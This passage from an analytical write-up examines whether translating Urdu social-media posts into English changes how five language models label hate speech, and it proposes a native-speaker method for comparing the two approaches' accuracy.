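| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.6% | 9.9% | 21.7% |

For every model, labels changed least often for the Roman Urdu and mixed posts, so the overall figures understate how often they changed for posts in Urdu script. Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest that this is because Roman Urdu shares more words and word fragments with English, but each kind of writing comes from a single dataset, and the mixed dataset has emotion labels.

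No labels changed in the English control because those posts needed no translation, so the two versions were identical. The researchers take this result as proof that language and script caused the changes elsewhere, but a model might also change some labels if an English post were merely reworded. Paraphrasing the control posts would show how many changes come from new wording alone.

### The 125-post check

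A model that translates its own input might make the same mistake in both steps, or introduce errors that another translator would avoid. Kara-Isitt and colleagues therefore retested 125 posts with translations from Google Translate and from the smallest version of NLLB (600 million parameters). They could retest only three of the five models because the hosting services had withdrawn access to the other two. The table shows their percentages as numbers of changed labels.

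| Model | Own translation | Google Translate | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 | 15 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 15 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 19 | 30 |

Google's translations led to about as many changes as the models' own, so self-translation doesn't seem to have inflated the main results. NLLB's translations led to more changes for every model. The researchers attribute this to lower translation quality, which is plausible, and a larger version of NLLB might have done better.

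Few of the extra label changes with NLLB were posts flagged only in English. With NLLB instead of Google, GPT-4o had 16 more changed labels but only four more posts of this kind. Claude had nine more changed labels and no more such posts. In the remaining extra changes, posts either lost a harmful label or switched between hate and offensive. This is consistent with the weaker translator softening posts, though the counts are small.

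### Which of the two labels is right?

GPT-4o flagged about 109 posts only when they were translated into English. Translation could therefore add anything from 109 correct flags to 109 false positives, depending on how many of those posts are hateful.

Posts flagged only in Urdu matter just as much, because an operator would stop catching them after switching to translation. The paper does not report how many there were. The last column of the table of five models combines them with posts that moved between hate and offensive, so for GPT-4o they could be anything from none to 15.6% of all posts. A chart of the label changes suggests that there were many for Llama and Qwen, whose labels moved noticeably from hate or offensive in Urdu to normal in English.

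The researchers didn't report either method's accuracy against the datasets' human labels. They do report that all five models, given the original text, called 1,216 posts normal that human annotators had labelled as hate. Those posts make up more than a fifth of all posts in the study, including the English ones, and far outnumber the posts that any model flagged only in English.

Those posts could reveal a serious weakness in direct classification, but the labels may also be wrong. In one early example, annotators labelled a post defending a religious minority as hate. The researchers also converted several labelling schemes into their three categories without checking the results. Having Urdu speakers review the 1,216 posts and counting how many the models flagged in translation would show whether translation recovers hate speech that direct classification misses.

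Human labels for both the original post and its translation would help separate translation errors from the model's own inconsistency. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) compared how people and a language model rated the urgency of emergency messages in several languages. People's ratings stayed largely consistent across languages, but the model rated the same message critical in English and Indonesian, low in Marathi and not urgent in Amharic. If bilingual readers gave an Urdu post and its English translation the same label but the model didn't, the model would be a more likely cause of the difference than the translation.

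### Models from late 2026

The five models in the Urdu study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably read Urdu better, which would weaken the case for translating. But newer models are also better at translating, so it is still unclear which method works better.

Evidence from more capable models is indirect. In *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society*, GPT-5 was the best model on the original Luxembourgish comments and on every translated version, and translation improved results only slightly. Translation hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hateful meme study, so it can remove information that even capable models need. CIBuzzBench tested still newer models, but not on translated posts.

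Even when a recent language model does the translation, it can change how people label a text. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how language models respond to factual errors, a lead annotator labelled responses that Gemini 3.5 Flash had translated into English. Native speakers then checked those labels against the original text and sometimes changed them. The study doesn't report how often they did so, and the labels concerned whether a response affirmed or challenged an error, not hate speech.

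An operator can compare the two methods on a current model without labelling every post. When both methods give a post the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so the post has no effect on the difference in accuracy. Only the disagreements need a human decision. With two possible labels, let *b* be the number of disagreements in which the direct label is right, *c* the number in which the translated label is right, and *N* the total number of posts. Then

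$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{direct}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{translated}} = \frac{b - c}{N}$$

Suppose a model labels 1,000 posts both directly and after translation into English, and the two labels disagree on 160 of them. Native speakers read those 160 posts in the original language, without seeing either label, and agree with the direct label 95 times and the translated one 65 times. Direct classification is then 3 percentage points more accurate. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur only about 2% of the time. Counting hateful and harmless posts separately would show whether direct classification catches more hate or produces fewer false positives.

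The shortcut can't find hateful posts that both methods miss. To find those, native speakers would also need to read a random sample of the posts that both methods labeled harmless. Because hate speech is rare, that sample may have to be large.
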